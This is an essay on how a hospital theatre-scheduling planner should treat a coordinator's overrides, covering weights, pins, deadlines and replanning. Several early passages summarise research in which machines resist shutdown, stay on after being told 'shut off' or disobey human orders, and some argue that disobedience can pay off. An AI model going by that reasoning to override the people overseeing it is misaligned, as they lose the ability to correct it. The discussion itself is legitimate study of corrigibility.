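The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, but only the machine knows which version its deletion code suits. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5, while running old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1. Matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If the machine always asks, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

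By analogy, a planner should ask when a wrong guess could do serious harm and otherwise act alone. Under this rule, it can start A while someone checks on C, since at worst C waits 30 minutes.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. The coordinator could enter all of the bedside findings and let the planner decide, or the planner could display all of its data and let the coordinator decide. Hospitals rarely manage either, because so much information never reaches the computer. The same problem affects *Human Control* (2023), which proves that a machine that learns people's goals will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, one of which is that the machine knows what the human has observed.

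Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information sometimes makes it optimal for the machine to defer less often. A hospital therefore can't assume that its planner should always defer more often to a coordinator who has a better display.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* drops the assumptions that the machine makes only one decision and that the human's answers carry no penalty. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, and corrigibility is a machine's readiness to accept correction.) Over 100 rounds, if the human answers the machine's first proposal with "shut off", the machine does better to stay on and propose something else. Adding "wait" as a third answer solves this, because the human can then reject a proposal without ending the game. A coordinator needs a similar option, because someone who can only accept the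 order A, B, C or insist on C, A, B may never see the compromise. When each answer carries a penalty, the best machine sometimes acts without asking.

Hospitals may also run several planners, for instance one for theatres and one for beds. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether machines that defer to humans individually still defer when they interact. If each machine expects the other to act first, waiting for approval puts it at a disadvantage. A theatre planner that waits for the coordinator could lose C's recovery bed to a patient whose planner didn't wait.

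### What obedience costs and what it protects against

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes an action and the human responds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting in which the human goes first. At each step, a person gives an order and the robot either follows it or does something else. The person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, and the robot must infer these weights from the orders. The person sometimes gives mistaken orders, more often when little is at stake.

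Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its best estimate of the weights, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the robot also learns the weights more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence.

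Whether a robot should follow an instruction or keep its plan depends on which features its model includes. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that obeyed every order. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some would have done better by obeying every order.

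Suppose the coordinator says to put patient B first, and the planner allows for uncertainty only in C's weight. Whatever that weight is, no order that starts with B scores best. B, A, C, for example, always scores exactly 30 worse than A, B, C. The planner would therefore reject the instruction however reliable the coordinator was, even though the coordinator may have a reason that the model has no field for, such as B's surgeon having to leave at three o'clock.

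If no weighting of the model's features could justify an instruction, the model may be incomplete. Milli and colleagues test for this by having the robot obey a fixed number of initial instructions, ten in their simulation, and check how many its model could have justified. Unless the model could have justified nearly all of them, the robot continues to obey. The test improved results for robots whose models were missing features, without worsening results for robots with complete models.

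*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the test can't catch. If the model treats two different actions as one, the machine's predictions look perfect while it keeps choosing the worse action. A planner that stored "C first" and "C first, with the senior anaesthetist" as the same instruction could make this mistake every day without recording a conflict.

Carey's main example gives the strongest support for a fixed rule. A machine has a 10% chance of a sign error in its objective, and the error matters in half of the possible situations. In the resulting 5% of cases, the machine takes an action that loses the human 50, whatever the human orders. The human can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so the expected result is negative. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine uses its faulty objective to decide whether to obey. If shutdown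 is hard-coded instead, the human can gain 1 when the machine works and lose nothing when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

Hard-coding fails again if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore wants a small, separate module, simple enough for people to verify. An ordinary scheduling program is unlikely to evade its supervisor, so this worry matters less here than the basic point that a planner shouldn't use a model to decide whether to accept a correction to that same model.

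### Who estimates p?

The coordinator could estimate p, but someone who has just said "C first" will probably put it close to 1. The planner could estimate it from past instructions, but errors in that estimate can raise the expected cost considerably. In the earlier example, suppose the true false-alarm rate is 4%, so that p is 0.71, but the planner estimates the rate at 25%, which gives 0.29. The planner then keeps the plan, at a true expected cost of 836, when following the instruction would have reduced it to 690. If the errors run the other way, the planner follows an instruction it should have declined, which raises the expected cost by 86, compared with 146 when it trusts the coordinator too little.

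The human and the planner may also start from different probabilities. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes in its example that human and machine share the same starting probabilities, but acknowledges in its conclusion that this is unlikely in real applications.

People also need time to estimate p. At p = 0.5, the compromise saves only 30 compared with following the instruction, which is the cost of two and a half idle minutes. If the staff take longer than that to agree on a probability, it would have been better to wheel C in at once. This argument applies only when a person has to supply the numbers, because a computer does the arithmetic instantly.

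A fixed rule can avoid the need to estimate p. If C's weight is either 4 or 10, keeping the plan is at most 300 worse than the best order, following the instruction is at most 240 worse, and the compromise, "Start the short case, then take C", is at most 120 worse. The compromise is therefore the safest of these rules when p is unknown. *Exact Competitive Ratios of Index Rules for Scheduling with Obligatory Testing* (2026) applies this kind of worst-case analysis to simple priority rules for jobs that all need a test first.

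The ranking changes if C could be much sicker, with a weight as high as 20. The compromise can then be 360 worse than the best schedule and the plan 1,200 worse, but following the instruction is at most 240 worse. Following the instruction therefore has the smallest worst-case loss when the planner might be missing something very serious, provided that A and B are as stable as their records suggest.

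A fixed rule also lets people prepare. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals would commit in advance to how it responds to commands, because people plan better when they know how it will react. If everyone knows that "C first" will stand, the anaesthetist can start getting C ready as soon as the coordinator says it, instead of waiting each time for the planner to recalculate.

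### The best case against always obeying

The main problem with always obeying is that serious deterioration may be rare. Suppose that only one patient in 100 has got worse, and that the coordinator catches 90% of these cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Fewer than one in six "C first" instructions is then correct. Following them costs 690 each time, while keeping the plan costs 533 on average. Even though this coordinator isn't careless, a planner with an accurate record of past instructions would be right not to follow "C first" automatically.

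Following instructions may also make them less informative. The off-switch game and the model of Milli and colleagues both assume that human and machine want the same thing. But surgeons compete for theatres, and some physicians already raise urgency scores to get their own patients in sooner. Once doctors learn that "C first" always works, they have a reason to press the coordinator for it more often. The false-alarm rate then rises and p falls, so the rule could become wrong within a year of the hospital introducing it, even if it was right at first.

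I find this argument convincing against obeying every instruction, but less convincing against obeying by default. A planner that declines an instruction for these reasons needs a good estimate of p, and perhaps nobody can supply one. Milli and colleagues similarly want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but to err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

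The planner can sometimes refuse an instruction without estimating how reliable the coordinator is. For example, if the order C, A, B would make A miss a start deadline, the planner can point this out before anyone moves C.

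## How an instruction is written into the schedule

Before a planner can apply or reject "C first", somebody has to encode it in a form the planner can compute with, such as a higher weight for C, a fixed place in the order or a deadline. A coordinator may regard these as the same instruction, but a higher weight doesn't guarantee that C goes first.

### A higher weight is only a request

Without any instruction, the planner ranks patients by their ratio of weight to duration, which gives the order A, B, C. This is Smith's rule, a classic result for scheduling jobs on a single machine. A's ratio is about 0.067, B's is 0.05 and C's is about 0.033.

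The rule works because swapping two neighbours in the queue affects nobody else. If A goes directly before B, B waits an extra 30 minutes, which costs 3 × 30 = 90. If B goes directly before A, A waits an extra 60 minutes, which costs 2 × 60 = 120, so A should go first. More generally, patient i should go before patient j if

w_i / p_i > w_j / p_j,

where w is the weight and p is the duration. Any order that breaks the rule contains a pair of neighbours that would cost less the other way round.

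This proof needs conditions that an urgent list often violates. *Deterministic Machine Scheduling Problems* gives the usual ones: every job is ready at the start, no job has a deadline, no job has to come before another, and a job runs to the end once it has begun. A patient who is still on the way from the ward breaks the first condition. Researchers have extended the rule to some costs that change over time (*Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling*) and to several kinds of required order between jobs (a chapter of *Elements of Scheduling*, 2020). Outside such cases, the planner has to search through possible schedules instead of sorting a list.

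Smith's rule also explains why raising C's weight to 7 moves C only to second place. C moves ahead of B once its weight exceeds 6, because 6/120 equals B's ratio, but it moves ahead of A only above 8. At 7, the total weighted waiting time is 660 for the order A, C, B and 690 for C, A, B. Suppose the coordinator marks C as "more urgent" and the software converts this to a weight of 7. If 7 reflects how much the coordinator thinks C's waiting matters, the planner is right to start with A, but if the coordinator meant that C must go next, the software has recorded a different instruction.

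The weight that C needs also depends on the other patients. C's operation lasts four times as long as A's, so C needs more than four times A's weight to go first. If someone corrects A's expected duration from 30 minutes to 20, the threshold rises from 8 to 12, and a weight of 9 no longer puts C first.

Timefold, a company that makes scheduling software, acknowledges in Timefold's *Constraints and score* that choosing a good weight is often difficult. It recommends letting users adjust weights on screen, and adds that an inaccurate weight does less damage than a mediocre algorithm. That may be true of a fleet of delivery vans. With three patients, any algorithm can check all six orders, so a wrong weight is a much likelier source of trouble. (Experiments have tested how people fare when they set such weights themselves.)

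### What a pin fixes

A coordinator who wants C to go first, whatever the weights are, can pin it to that position. The planner then arranges A and B around C, which stays first even if its weight falls to 0. Timefold's *Modeling building blocks* describes a pin as a yes-or-no field attached to an item, such as a lecture that needs a room and a time. While the field is set to yes, the solver can't move that item. In OptaPlanner, Timefold's predecessor, the solver doesn't undo a pin "regardless of the constraints", according to OptaPlanner's *Annotation Type PlanningPin*.

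A pin can fix more than the coordinator asked for. OptaPlanner's pin covers everything the solver decides about an item, so pinning C's start time would also fix C's theatre. Timefold's *Real-time planning* describes a similar limit in Timefold's software for scheduling jobs on machines. A pin there fixes a job's machine, start and end, so users must also pin every job before it on the same machine. Someone who wanted C second would also have to fix who goes first. For ordered lists, Timefold's solver can instead freeze the first few places and leave the rest movable, so freezing only the first place, with C in it, expresses "C first" exactly.

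Many instructions are looser than that. "C before B" fixes the order of C and B but lets A go anywhere. The best schedule that satisfies it is A, C, B, which costs 570, or 120 more than the plan. If the software only lets the coordinator pin a patient to first place, the coordinator has to choose C, A, B, and the extra cost doubles to 240.

Pins are also useful for finding out how much an instruction would worsen the schedule. Timefold's *Manual intervention*, a guide for staff rosters, suggests pinning part of a schedule to answer "what would the result be if" questions. A planner could solve the list once with C pinned and once without, and show the coordinator how the two results compare before anyone moves a patient.

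A pin guarantees only a position, so it can conflict with a safety rule, and products handle that conflict differently. Infor's *Using the Honor Employee Fixed Status rule with other rules* explains that the company's staff scheduling software gives employees their fixed shifts even when they are unavailable. But if a fixed shift violates a hard constraint, the optimiser creates no schedule. Visma's *Prioritization Locked Shift Infeasibilities* gives an example in which the company's software returns the name of the offending shift. Timefold's solver normally returns the least bad schedule it can find and counts the broken constraints in its score. An operating department could work with a named conflict or a flawed schedule, but losing the whole afternoon's list because of one pin would be worse than having no planner.

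### A deadline also records the reason

The coordinator could instead enter that C must start within 15 minutes, and the planner could rank meeting this deadline above any reduction in waiting time. C then has to go first, because even the shortest operation, A's, takes 30 minutes. The best order is C, A, B.

Entering the deadline produces the same order as a pin, but it also gives the planner the reason for that order. Suppose cleaning will keep this theatre closed for another 20 minutes, while the theatre next door will be free in 10. If the coordinator has pinned C to this theatre, C starts five minutes too late, whereas a planner that has the deadline moves C next door.

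The stated reason has to be true. If the coordinator wants C first because C's surgeon must leave at three, entering a 15-minute medical deadline produces the right order but puts a false statement about C's health into the record. Some physicians already raise urgency scores to help their patients. They could do the same with deadlines, and the effect would be greater because a deadline outranks every weight.

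Timefold's solver implements this ranking with score levels, which work like the ordered priorities that Dexter's team proposed for the day of surgery. A schedule that breaks a million lower-ranked constraints but no hard ones beats a schedule that breaks only one hard constraint. Developers can add enough levels for all four of the team's priorities.

Timefold warns against using a very large penalty instead of ranked levels, even though it looks simpler. Suppose that missing C's deadline adds a 500-point penalty. With three patients, the planner puts C first, because doing so adds only 240 points. With three more patients like B in the queue, putting C first adds 600 points, so the planner leaves C until last, even though C's condition is the same. With ranked levels, the length of the queue does not affect whether C goes first.

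Strict ranking works less well for lower-priority constraints. One minute of predicted overrun outweighs any amount of waiting, but nobody can predict the end of an operating day to the minute. Timefold advises against giving every constraint its own level because the ranking is absolute. A planner could reduce the problem by treating overruns as equal if they differ by less than, for example, 15 minutes. Someone has to make such choices in advance, because developers set the number of levels when they build the program and a coordinator can't add one during a shift.

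### When the demands are impossible

Suppose that C must start within 15 minutes and B must start within 100. If C goes first, the theatre is busy until minute 120. If B goes first, C can't start before minute 60. With one theatre, no order meets both deadlines:

| Order | B late (min) | C late (min) | Total lateness (min) | Waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 75 | 75 | 450 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 75 | 75 | 480 |
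| A, C, B | 50 | 15 | 65 | 570 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 45 | 45 | 600 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 690 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 720 |

A coordinator can quickly see the problem with three patients, but with thirty patients and several theatres, nobody can tell from the message "no schedule exists" which demand to give up. Solvers can narrow this down by finding a set of demands that can't all be met together but could be if any one of them were dropped. *GRBcomputeIIS*, in the manual for the widely used optimisation program Gurobi, calls this an irreducible inconsistent subsystem.

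One way to find such a set is to delete demands one at a time, an approach that CPMpy's *Solving with assumptions* includes among the tools of a Python modelling library. Suppose that A must also start within 200 minutes, so that there are three demands:

1. Remove A's demand and solve again. There is still no schedule, so A's demand plays no part in this conflict and stays out.
2. Remove B's demand. A schedule now exists, so B's demand goes back in.
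3. Remove C's demand. A schedule exists again, so C's demand goes back in.

The conflict is therefore between B's deadline and C's. The method runs the solver once for each demand, which may take too long for a large schedule when patients are waiting.

Such a set may not be the smallest or the only one. If A had to start within ten minutes, A's deadline would conflict with C's as well. A coordinator who saw only the conflict between B and C might postpone B and still have no schedule, so it matters which conflict appears first. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) presents a method that uses the user's ranking of the constraints to choose which conflict to show, on the grounds that people want explanations containing the constraints they care about most.

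A conflict is also easier to understand if it lists only things that the reader can change. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* gives the example of a factory that can make ten units of a product today, while one customer wants eight and another wants five. The planner can't raise today's capacity, so the program treats it as fixed and reports the two orders. The planner can then delay one, buy more stock elsewhere or pay a penalty. In the theatre, the durations are fixed, but the two deadlines can be challenged. If the coordinator can open a second theatre, the conflict should also list "one theatre", because opening another would allow both deadlines to be met.

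### Relaxing a demand without hiding it

The planner can allow lateness at a penalty instead of asking which demand to drop. PyOptInterface's *Infeasibility Analysis* describes this as solving a weaker problem to find which constraints the solution violates and by how much. If reducing total lateness takes priority over reducing waiting, the best order is C, B, A, with C on time and B 20 minutes late.

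If lateness only adds a penalty to the total, the schedule depends on the size of that penalty. At 4 points per minute, A, B, C totals 450 + 75 × 4 = 750, while C, B, A totals 720 + 20 × 4 = 800. A coordinator who entered an urgent deadline for C would get the original plan back, with C starting 75 minutes too late. The planner switches to C, B, A only when the penalty exceeds about 4.9 points per minute. The coordinator could not tell from the new schedule that the program had considered the deadline and that other terms in the total had outweighed it.

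Even when lateness is the top priority, a late minute may harm one patient more than the other. If it does more than 2.25 times as much harm to B as to C, the better order is B, C, A, which makes C 45 minutes late and B on time. Comparing these harms is a clinical judgement, so a clinician should see the choice.

A useful message would therefore name the smallest change that makes a schedule possible. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts Through Constraint Relaxations* studies explanations of the form "if the deadline was 1 hour later, it would work". For the theatre, the options are to give B 20 more minutes, give C 45 more minutes or find another theatre. *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation* presents an algorithm that loosens timing constraints as little as possible instead of removing them and can allow for uncertain durations.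 Uncertainty matters here because C's operation may take 140 minutes instead of 120, and then 20 extra minutes for B won't be enough.

*Neptune* (Berry, Bulka and colleagues, 2008) describes a planning system that displays conflicts in red and attaches possible resolutions. Users can preview the consequences of each resolution before choosing one, or leave the conflict in place. They can also right-click an activity and lock it to its current time. The design is sensible, but Berry and colleagues acknowledge that they need experience with real problems before claiming it works in practice, and that their program doesn't yet scale to large problems.

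The strongest reason to display a conflict is that other people act on the instruction. Once the coordinator has said that C goes next, an anaesthetist may begin preparing C and a nurse may tell B's family to expect a delay. If the planner drops the instruction without a message, staff will be preparing for one operation while the schedule lists another. Showing the conflict also takes time, so the planner should display a provisional order while it waits for an answer. Here C, B, A is a reasonable choice because it gets C into theatre at once and leaves 100 minutes to find B another room before B's deadline.

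### Learning priorities from past choices

All of these encodings require somebody to state what they want, which experienced schedulers often find difficult. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning schedulers' priorities from what they do. Each time an expert chooses a task, the program compares it with every task the expert could have chosen instead. If a coordinator picks C from A, B and C, the program records that the coordinator preferred C to both A and B. It records nothing about A against B, since the choice doesn't show which of them the coordinator prefers.

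Each comparison between two tasks uses features such as deadline, duration and required equipment, along with general conditions such as how many staff are idle. A classifier trained on these comparisons predicts which of two tasks the expert would rank higher. The program uses these predictions to rank a new list of tasks, then schedules the top one. Gombolay and colleagues found that 15 demonstrated schedules were enough for it to choose the correct task with up to 95% accuracy on artificial problems. At that accuracy, a day with ten independent decisions would include at least one mismatch about 40% of the time.

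The method also learned well from a demonstrator who chose wrongly up to 20% of the time. This suggests that it can tolerate occasional mistakes, but it can still pick up habits. If physicians regularly give higher urgency to patients who telephone often, and the file records the calls, the program can learn to put frequent callers first. It would then do so more consistently than the physicians did, and for patients they never met.

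Gombolay and colleagues recognise that the quality of demonstrations limits what such methods can learn. In a simulated task of defending ships against missiles, their program outperformed the average human expert in a significant share of scenarios, but they had trained it on 15 perfect schedules, and hospitals don't have schedules that they know to be perfect. They also discuss an earlier method by Zheng and colleagues that gives less weight to untrustworthy demonstrators. This method requires an accurate measure of each person's trustworthiness, which brings back the problem of estimating how often a coordinator's "C first" is correct. Experts may also differ in style. When Sammut and colleagues trained an autopilot on human flights, the pilots flew the same plan so differently that the system learned a separate model for each one.

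There is a safer way to use what the program learns. In a second technique, Gombolay and colleagues let the learned model propose a first schedule and then had an exact solver search for the best one. A good first schedule lets the solver discard many alternatives without examining them. This found optimal solutions up to 9.5 times faster than optimisation alone, including for problems twice as complex as any in the demonstrations. Bad habits in the demonstrations can slow this search, but they can't change which schedule scores best. The objective still has to come from somewhere else, so the hospital must still decide what the weights and deadlines are. (Nurses and doctors have also tested advice that the program learned from labour-ward nurses.)

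Learned priorities can reduce how many instructions a coordinator has to give, but they don't guarantee anything about patient C this afternoon. If C has deteriorated in a way the features don't capture, the model will rank C as though C's condition hadn't changed.

### What an override form should record

The most important thing to record about an override is what kind of change it makes. Timefold's solver separates problem facts, which stay the same while it computes, from planning variables, which it is free to change. The priorities in the objective are separate from both. "C first" could be a change to any of them:

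| What changes | Example entry | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "C must start by 14:05 because of falling blood pressure" | Finds the best order that meets the new deadline |
| A priority | "For today, count waiting more than overrun" | Weighs every case differently, including cases that nobody mentioned |
| One assignment | "C next in theatre 1 because the surgeon leaves at three" | Keeps C in place and arranges the other cases around it |

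Mixing these up causes errors later. If a coordinator has new observations but the form only allows a pin, C goes first in theatre while the ward and the recovery unit still have the morning's observations. If the coordinator changes a general priority just to move C, other patients move as well. If the form records a surgeon's departure as a medical deadline, a program later trained on the record will treat C as an example of a critically ill patient.

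The scope should state which patients, theatres and decisions the instruction covers, so that "C before B" isn't treated as "C first". It should also state when the instruction expires, since the right order may change within two hours.

Without a recorded reason, a reviewer can't tell whether an override was based on new information, a preference or a mistake. The reason needs a short category and room for a few words of free text. Categories such as "clinical change", "staff" or "equipment" make overrides easy to count, but they leave out details like an assistant being busy in another theatre.

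The form should record who decided on an instruction separately from who typed it. If a surgeon phones and the coordinator enters "C first", the form should include both names, because a hospital may want to know whether the same surgeon made many of the requests.

An instruction should also include both the time somebody observed the problem and the time somebody entered the instruction. If a clinician decides at 13:50 that C must start within 15 minutes, and the coordinator enters this at 14:00, only five minutes are left. If the form stores only the time of entry, the deadline will appear to be 14:15 instead of 14:05.

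Nobody will fill in all of this while an operating theatre stands empty. At the original weights, each idle minute carries a penalty of 9, so a two-minute form adds 18 to the penalty for every override. The software can fill in the typist's name and the time of entry. Before the planner responds, the coordinator needs to give only the patient, the kind of change and any deadline, and can add the rest once C is on the way to theatre.

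## How the schedule is recomputed during a shift

An instruction that was right when the coordinator gave it can be wrong an hour later. Suppose the theatre team followed "C first" and started C's operation at minute 0, to finish at minute 120. The coordinator also pinned B second, so A goes last. This order scores 720, while C, A, B would score 690, so the pin makes the schedule 30 worse. At minute 60, patient D arrives, with a weight of 5 and an operation that takes 60 minutes.

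### One round of replanning

Each round starts with a trigger. *Managerial Decision-making for Daily Case Allocation Scheduling* lists some common ones in hospitals: staff discover another illness just before anaesthesia, an operation runs longer or shorter than planned, or several emergencies arrive together. A new instruction from the supervisor is also a trigger. Duma and Aringhieri (2018), in *The management of non-elective patients*, give a formula for detecting delays. A theatre's session is late when

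time elapsed + expected duration of the remaining cases > length of the session.

If the theatre has staff for 240 minutes, then A, B and C fit, because they take 210. With D added, 150 minutes of work remain at minute 120, so the session would last 270 minutes, which is 30 too long. Changing the order of A, B and D doesn't shorten the session, so somebody has to postpone a patient or approve overtime from a shared allowance.

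The planner next fixes completed operations, the operation in progress and pins, which it may not change. Many planners also have a frozen window, the next stretch of the schedule, which the planner may not change on its own. *A Reinforcement-learning-based Column Generation Algorithm for Integrated Operating Room Planning and Scheduling* (2026) tests this over days instead of minutes. On synthetic data, its program froze the first two days of a schedule, added three emergencies on the third day and optimised the rest again. The cost rose by 4.13% on average, but that includes the three extra operations, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

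In the theatre, a 30-minute window would give staff time to fetch and prepare the next patient. At minute 60, the window would end at minute 90, before B starts, so the planner could still move B if it were not pinned. If D had arrived at minute 100, the window would have covered B's start, and the planner would have had to keep B next even without a pin. The coordinator could still have moved B, because the window restricts only the planner.

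Everything else can change, but D can enter only at a moment when a theatre becomes available, which Duma and Aringhieri call a break-in moment. With one theatre, the first break-in moment after D's arrival is at minute 120. Hospitals with many theatres have more break-in moments and can spread them out by choosing the order of elective cases. *Simulation-based evaluation of operating room management policies* describes the university hospital in Augsburg, which keeps one of its 18 theatres for emergencies only, so a patient like D might not displace anyone there.

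The solver's time limit depends on when staff must act. If it takes 20 minutes to fetch and prepare a patient, somebody must settle the order by minute 100, which leaves 40 minutes to compute a schedule, ask about it and get an answer. For a short list, computing the schedule takes little of that time. In one example from *Managing daily surgery schedules in a teaching hospital*, the solver found the best new schedule 15 seconds after a 25-minute delay had made the old one unworkable.

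In the Isala program, the manager chooses one theatre to adjust and can compare each department's penalty under the current schedule and the three proposed ones. Van Essen and colleagues explain that the hospital preferred to adjust one theatre at a time because changing several at once would make the reasoning hard to follow and the changes harder to accept.

### What to do with the old pin

The price of a pin is the cost of the best schedule that respects it minus the cost of the best schedule without it. If D's waiting time counts from minute 60, the best order after C is D, A, B:

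5 × 60 + 2 × 180 + 3 × 210 = 1,290.

With B pinned next, the best order is B, D, A:

3 × 120 + 5 × 120 + 2 × 240 = 1,440.

Pinning B next now worsens the planner's objective by 150 rather than 30, although nothing about B has changed. The instruction also implies a stronger claim than before, because D's arrival raised the weight above which B belongs next from 4 to 5. A coordinator who privately thinks that B's weight is 4.5 was right to pin B at minute 0 but would be wrong to insist on it at minute 60.

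The planner could keep the pin. Staff can then rely on the announcement that B is next, and the schedule still accounts for any reason the coordinator had, such as B's surgeon leaving early. But D waits two hours instead of one. And if the planner keeps every pin, nobody reviews them, so a shift could end with several pins that made sense only earlier in the day.

A pin that lasts only until the next event is hardly an instruction, because on a busy day the coordinator would have to repeat it after every arrival. Dropping the pin as soon as something changes saves 150 in the calculation, but the 1,290 doesn't include the loss if B's surgeon leaves before minute 210 and B loses the operation.

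An expiry time is a compromise, and its result depends heavily on the time chosen. If the pin lasts 90 minutes, the planner then switches to D, A, B. If it lasts 150 minutes, B is already in theatre when the pin lapses. Nobody has compared B with D in either case. Expiry works better when the reason for the pin has an end, as in "until the blood results are back" or "until the surgeon leaves at three".

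The fourth policy is to ask the coordinator when the price passes a limit, say 100. D's arrival triggers the question, and C's operation has an hour left, so the coordinator can answer as late as minute 100 without leaving the theatre empty. Asking is the best of the four policies here. It would be less attractive if the theatre were already empty, because each idle minute would add 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 to the cost, and 15 minutes of discussion would cancel the whole saving.

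The limit should apply to how much the pin's penalty has increased since the coordinator last approved it. If the coordinator knowingly accepted a penalty of 200, the planner shouldn't ask again because it has reached 210. The planner also needs a default in case nobody answers. Keeping the pin is sensible if D can safely wait until minute 180, because staff are already preparing B. If D must start before then, D should go first.

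The question should offer more options than "keep" and "drop", because the coordinator may have meant only that B should go before A. The order D, B, A respects that and costs 1,320, which is 30 more than the best order and the same increase the coordinator accepted at the start.

### Repairing a schedule or starting again

Pins protect individual decisions. To protect the schedule as a whole, a planner can add a stability penalty to its objective:

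total = weighted waiting time + σ × (change from the old schedule),

where σ is the penalty for one unit of change. The formula looks simple, but the result depends on how the planner measures change. Suppose that the coordinator has released the pin, but that staff are still following the order B, A. Four orders are worth considering, since the other two are no better than D, A, B on any measure:

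| Order after C | Waiting cost | Pairs swapped | Patients moved | Minutes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, A, B | 1,290 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| D, B, A | 1,320 | 0 | 2 | 120 |
| B, D, A | 1,440 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| B, A, D | 1,470 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner adds a penalty of more than 30 for each swapped pair, the best order is D, B, A. If it instead adds more than 2 for each minute a start time moves, the best order is B, A, D, which puts the patient with the highest weight last. Both measures have a practical basis. At Isala, swaps create work for the logistics department, which lays out instruments in the order of the operations, while patients and wards care how far a start time moves.

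Stability should therefore rank below medical deadlines. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), a study of programs that revise travel plans, uses this kind of ranking, in which a revised plan must be workable before it matters how few bookings change. If D must start by minute 150, both orders that begin with B are ruled out, whatever the value of σ.

Counting changes to the schedule can still miss work that staff have already done. If B is waiting outside the theatre, staff who put D first must also find somewhere for B to wait. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for each fact about the world that a plan changes. In their example, two delivery plans score the same before the penalty, but one changes six facts and the other changes only four because it returns the truck to where it started.

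A planner can also limit changes by repairing the old schedule instead of computing a new one. One program in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) freezes the steps already carried out, finds the step that no longer works and rebuilds the plan around it. This would not help with D, because B and A can both still go ahead as planned. A theatre planner would need a repair that keeps the order B, A and finds the best place to insert D. The result is D, B, A, which is only 30 worse than the best new schedule.

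Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when a slightly worse repair is worth keeping. Repair is better if

σ × (change from replanning − change from repair) > loss in quality + extra computing cost of repair.

For the three patients, computation is negligible and the loss in quality is 30, so repair is better if avoiding one swap is worth more than 30. Tewari assumes that repair never changes a plan more than replanning does. An experiment by Fox and colleagues, which Tewari cites, provides some evidence for this, since repair changed 8.9% of a plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66%. But the assumption fails in the theatre if the planner measures change in minutes, because repair (D, B, A) moves patients by 120 minutes in total and replanning (D, A, B) by only 90.

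Tewari also shows why a long list in one theatre is fragile. If each case depends on the one before it, a problem with one of eight cases, chosen at random, affects 4.5 cases on average, including itself. If the eight cases are spread over four theatres, it affects 1.5. The more of a plan a problem affects, the stronger the case for starting again. These results are about a mathematical model, and Tewari checked them numerically but not on hospital data. A hospital would still have to choose σ.

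### Five computational studies

Five studies show what replanning programs can do. The Isala study and a much smaller replay of a single schedule use real theatre schedules. The other three use synthetic data or a laboratory task. Only the laboratory trial involved a live person, who was a worker and not a supervisor.

Van Essen and colleagues had records of 1,168 operations over 27 days, including 354 emergencies. They first used an exact solver to recompute each day's schedule at 10 a.m., noon and 2 p.m. In 1,195 decisions about operations that hadn't started, the solver moved a start time 848 times but swapped two operations only once and cancelled only one, so the team built a simpler program that keeps the order and only shifts operations or adds breaks of up to an hour. With four operations left in a theatre, there are 125 possible schedules, so the program can check them all.

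In a simulation of the same 27 days, the program reduced the average daily penalty from 87 to 45. A solver that knew every duration and emergency in advance reached 36. Most of the reduction came from avoiding cancellations, while the penalties for overtime and crowded recovery beds rose. The result is promising, but the program optimised almost the same penalties that the team used to judge it. Each emergency also went into the theatre where it had actually taken place, so the simulation didn't test the choice of theatre. The program also never changes the order of operations already on the list, so it could not propose putting a scheduled patient first, however ill that patient became.

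*A Digital Twin Based Decision Support System* (2025) suggests that scores for overtime and theatre use can miss differences that staff would notice. It replays a day on which a theatre manager added two urgent cases to the end of two theatres' lists. Simple insertion rules gave the same overtime and theatre use, because both cases came too late for normal hours. But one rule would have reopened a theatre that had been closed for several hours.

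*Operations Research for Pediatric Elective Surgery Planning* (Doneda, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does most of its computing before the shift. It produces a main schedule for children's day surgery and a back-up schedule for each disruption on a list. The list covers any patient not turning up and an emergency lasting one, two or four hours that starts in any 15-minute slot. Emergencies go to the first theatre that becomes free. Unaffected patients keep their places, and displaced patients get a new date within a week.

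At the Buzzi Children's Hospital in Milan, 178 of 1,086 scheduled procedures were cancelled less than 24 hours beforehand, which shows the need for back-up schedules. However, Doneda and colleagues tested their model on synthetic patients and call it "still theoretical". In 48 test problems with up to 120 patients, a full set of schedules took about 16 minutes to compute on average. Making the main schedule compatible with the back-ups worsened its score by roughly 2% to 4%. The back-ups assume at most one disruption a day, so a second emergency would require a new computation. A coordinator's override might also require one, because the back-ups start from a schedule that staff would no longer be following.

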